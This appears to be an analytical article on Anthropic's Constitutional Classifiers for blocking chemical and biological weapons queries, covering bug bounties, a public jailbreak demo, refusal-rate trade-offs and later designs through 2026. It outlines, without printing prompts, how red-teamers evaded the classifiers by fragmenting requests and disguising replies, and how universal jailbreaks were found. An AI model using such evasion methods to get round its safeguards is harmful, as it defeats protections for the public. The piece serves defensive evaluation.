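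Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer measure effort by plotting, for each red-teamer, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer would score each answer on a scale from useless to as helpful as an unrestricted one, and compare the hours with estimates of how long a novice would be willing to spend. For the comparison to be cautious, the red-teamers would have to be more capable than the novices on average, with competitive resources and good incentives.

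Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research, described the aim similarly. "We're not saying the system is bulletproof," he told MIT Technology Review, adding that enough effort would deter many people. The bounty could have provided evidence of how much effort a jailbreak took, because Anthropic had the usage logs and graded the answers. But Sharma and colleagues published the total hours and the number of successes separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how many hours the best participants needed to get their sixth answer.

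## What did the protection cost, and did later versions hold?

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues say this was because they prioritized robustness when they designed the classifiers and chose how readily the classifiers would block. The prototype also took a lot of compute to run, since each classifier was as large as the model it guarded.

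Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. Suppose a disguised question about a nerve agent scores 0.4 and a student's question about pesticides scores 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 lets both through, 0.35 blocks only the attack, and 0.25 blocks both. If the scores were reversed, no threshold would block the attack without also blocking the student's question. Anthropic would then need a better classifier, or would have to choose between letting the attack through and blocking the student.

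Using two classifiers adds to the false alarms, because either one can block a conversation. If each wrongly blocked a quarter of harmless conversations, independently of the other, together they would block 1 − 0.75², or about 44%. (The quarter is an invented figure.)

The high refusal rate also limits what the bounty can show about a usable product. An attacker gets past a filter by making a harmful request look like a harmless one. A filter that blocks nearly half of all ordinary conversations probably blocks most of those about chemistry or biology, which leaves an attacker few harmless requests to imitate. A usable product has to answer many of the questions the prototype refused, which gives attackers more requests to imitate.

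### The redesign

Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that needed less compute and refused less. They fine-tuned them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using a smaller model would probably have weakened the defense on its own, since larger classifiers did better in their experiments. But they also added more training data and more ways of varying the examples, both of which helped. They greatly expanded the constitution's list of harmless topics too, so that the classifiers saw more examples of what to allow.

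To choose new thresholds, the researchers first set limits on false alarms. They then tried many pairs of thresholds, one for each classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. For example, on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system's refusal rate could be at most 0.5 percentage points higher than Claude's without classifiers.

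The redesigned system refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic when using the bounty's CBRN constitution. It also did better than the prototype on the replayed bounty prompts. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the new system, because participants had spent two months adapting their prompts to the prototype's weaknesses and had never seen its replacement.

Anthropic more fully tested a separate version of the classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons and guarded the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. The increase in refusals, measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, amounts to about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant.

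Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts to test this version's robustness. Of these, 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. The 86% is much higher than the 14% of replayed bounty prompts that worked on Claude without classifiers, mainly because the researchers had removed any synthetic prompt that failed even on a helpful-only model, whereas most of the bounty prompts did fail on one.

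An average refusal rate over all traffic doesn't show which users are refused most. Most people never ask about toxins, but a chemist may do so every day. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. In one experiment described in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, the classifiers wrongly blocked 17.9% of the biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also blocked 72.3% of a practical virology test that leaves out clearly hazardous information. Anthropic counted those blocks as evidence of good coverage, though a working virologist might see them as a nuisance. The company lets some customers apply for exemptions after manual vetting.

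### The February 2025 demo

Anthropic opened a chemical-weapons version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. The conditions differed from the bounty's in several ways.

| | 2024 bounty | February 2025 demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Invited applicants | Anyone |
| Duration | About two months | One week |
| Target queries | Ten, on CBRN weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, usually with one retry | Repeated automated grading |
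| Top prize | Up to $15,000 per report | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |

Most of these differences helped the attackers. They could keep adjusting an answer until it passed, and their method had to work in only one field. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have patched them in a real deployment. But participants had only that week, and Anthropic did not announce the prizes until the third day.

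Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a two-person team, had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because that participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially change the method for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to every question, but used more than one method. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

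A method that had succeeded on seven questions still needed more work to succeed on the eighth. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the last question took everyone who finished all eight at least three more hours of active effort.

The demo's published total is about 3,700 hours, close to the bounty's, but it covers only the 339 people who passed at least one question. All 13,960 participants together spent more than 10,000 hours. The bounty's total seems to include people who barely took part, so the larger figure may be the fairer comparison. But many of those hours came from people who never passed the first question, and their attempts provide little evidence of how the system would hold up against experts.

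The demo shows that a more usable version could be broken, but not why it broke when the prototype hadn't. Anthropic lowered the refusal rate, improved the feedback and narrowed the subject all at once, and any of these changes could explain the difference.

### The May 2025 bounty

The next bounty tested classifiers meant for release. Until 18 May, participants attacked an updated system protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic then moved them to a new program on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025).

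Anthropic's safeguards report is vague about the result. It says the bounty and other red-teaming had found several ways to extract information the classifiers were supposed to block. In most cases, the answers obtained this way were much worse than an unguarded model's. Anthropic's companion report on the ASL-3 protections refers to "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". Both reports say Anthropic had found effective fixes.

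*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for what was probably the same bounty. It doesn't name the bounty, but it describes red-teaming of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with separate input and output classifiers. Participants found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target queries with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 worked on all eight queries.

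In 2024, Anthropic required a jailbreak to elicit half the detail on every query to win the top prize. By that standard, the newer system had four universal jailbreaks. The people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average, about as long as the average active participant spent on the prototype without finding any. However, the newer system was far more usable, refusing only 0.073% of production traffic.

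Anthropic had seen better results when it replayed old attacks. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, it tested its new classifiers on prompts that had succeeded in the earlier bounty. They blocked 98.3%, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. The new classifiers were probably close to those in the May bounty. If so, they were better than the older system at stopping the previous year's attacks but still failed to stop some new ones.

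This also helps explain a sentence in a 2026 post by Anthropic, which says that "one universal jailbreak was found" in a bug bounty on the first generation of classifiers. That description fits the February demo, which had cash prizes. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* confirms that the company helped to run the demo, and the post quotes the results of the chemical-weapons version just before the sentence. The sentence can't refer to the 2024 bounty, which found no universal jailbreaks. It also doesn't fit the later bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which found four that the post doesn't mention.

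### Patching instead of perfection

By May 2025 Anthropic no longer expected to prevent every universal jailbreak. Its safeguards report predicted that highly effective, publicly known ones would be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. Achieving that depends on finding and fixing them quickly, which the 2024 bounty turned out to be useful for testing.

Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the bounty and split them by date. It had a language model write many variations on the earlier attacks, then trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of the later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on the GPQA biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably correct this. If they didn't, repeated patches of this kind could slowly bring back the prototype's main problem, which was refusing too many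 harmless requests. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, although putting it into production could take days.

Anthropic also changed its position on software faults. In 2024 it did not count the submission that exploited a delay in cutting off replies. The 2025 safeguards report says Anthropic recognizes jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

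### Constitutional Classifiers++

The old output classifier evaluated Claude's replies without the user's questions, so attackers had learned to get Claude to write replies that looked harmless on their own. They also split harmful requests into harmless-looking pieces to get past the input classifier.

Such attacks often made Claude less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions from GPQA. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The gap worried them because it suggests someone could find an attack that lowers accuracy even less.

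Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the question. It found more of the disguised answers but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, Anthropic added a cheaper classifier that checked every exchange first and passed only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Frequent false alarms from the cheaper classifier were acceptable because each one led to a second check instead of a refusal.

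The final version replaced the lightweight first-stage classifier with a linear probe. The probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful by taking a weighted sum of Claude's activations, the internal numerical states Claude produces as it writes. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which averaged the probe's score with that of a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, weighting the two nearly equally. Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

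The table gives the results of red-teaming and deployment for each design. Costs are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| System | Red-teaming queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of production traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
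| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic during December 2025 and measured a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic's 2026 post calls this an 87% drop from the original classifiers, but the comparison is with the chemical-weapons version's 0.38 percentage points. Compared with the system tested on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the drop is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused less. Cost improved more. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

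Red-teamers made 198,000 queries to the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no method that answered all eight queries at half detail. This is encouraging, but the numbers are small. At the old pair's rate of 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, one would expect about 3.7 in 198,000, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. For jailbreaks that answered everything, one would expect about 1.1 at the old rate, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none. These calculations treat each query as an independent try, which is inaccurate but doesn't obviously bias the comparison in either direction.

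The later test was also harder on the system. Anthropic raised the top reward and gave participants sample questions with their rubrics. It also paid a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail in an unguarded model's answers. The 2024 bounty had paid nothing extra for going beyond half, and the bonus partly corrected that.

In 2024, about 4,700 hours of work on the prototype produced nine reports that answered at least seven of ten queries at half detail. At that rate, 1,736 hours would have produced about three. The final system's test produced one in that time, which answered at least six of eight queries. The queries and the guarded models were different, so this rough comparison can't establish that the final system was stronger. But it suggests that the final system recovered roughly the prototype's robustness while refusing about one conversation in 2,000 instead of nearly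 one in two.

Nobody in the bounty found a way to make the two-stage system answer every query in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss attacks that better-equipped people will find.

### Claude Fable 5 and the return of broad blocking

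In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much more capable model, and again accepted a great many false alarms. Anthropic says it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and it wanted to make the model available to people in other fields. Anthropic describes this as a wider "safety margin", meaning that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The blocking was less disruptive to users than in the prototype, because a blocked question went to a less capable Claude model instead of getting no answer.

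Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The 0.05% refusal rate from December 2025 is a poor guide to Fable's, because Fable has had different safeguards and thresholds.

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed a claimed jailbreak of the new model soon after the launch. Another technique led to US export controls, and Fable 5 returned around the start of July with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure describes a patch against a known attack, so it is closer to the replay tests than to a bounty. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a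 critical-severity jailbreak and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but those results are for safeguards against cyberattacks.

Classifiers also protect only the traffic they check. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for about 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

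The latest release, in November 2026, handles the trade-off partly by separating users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos.
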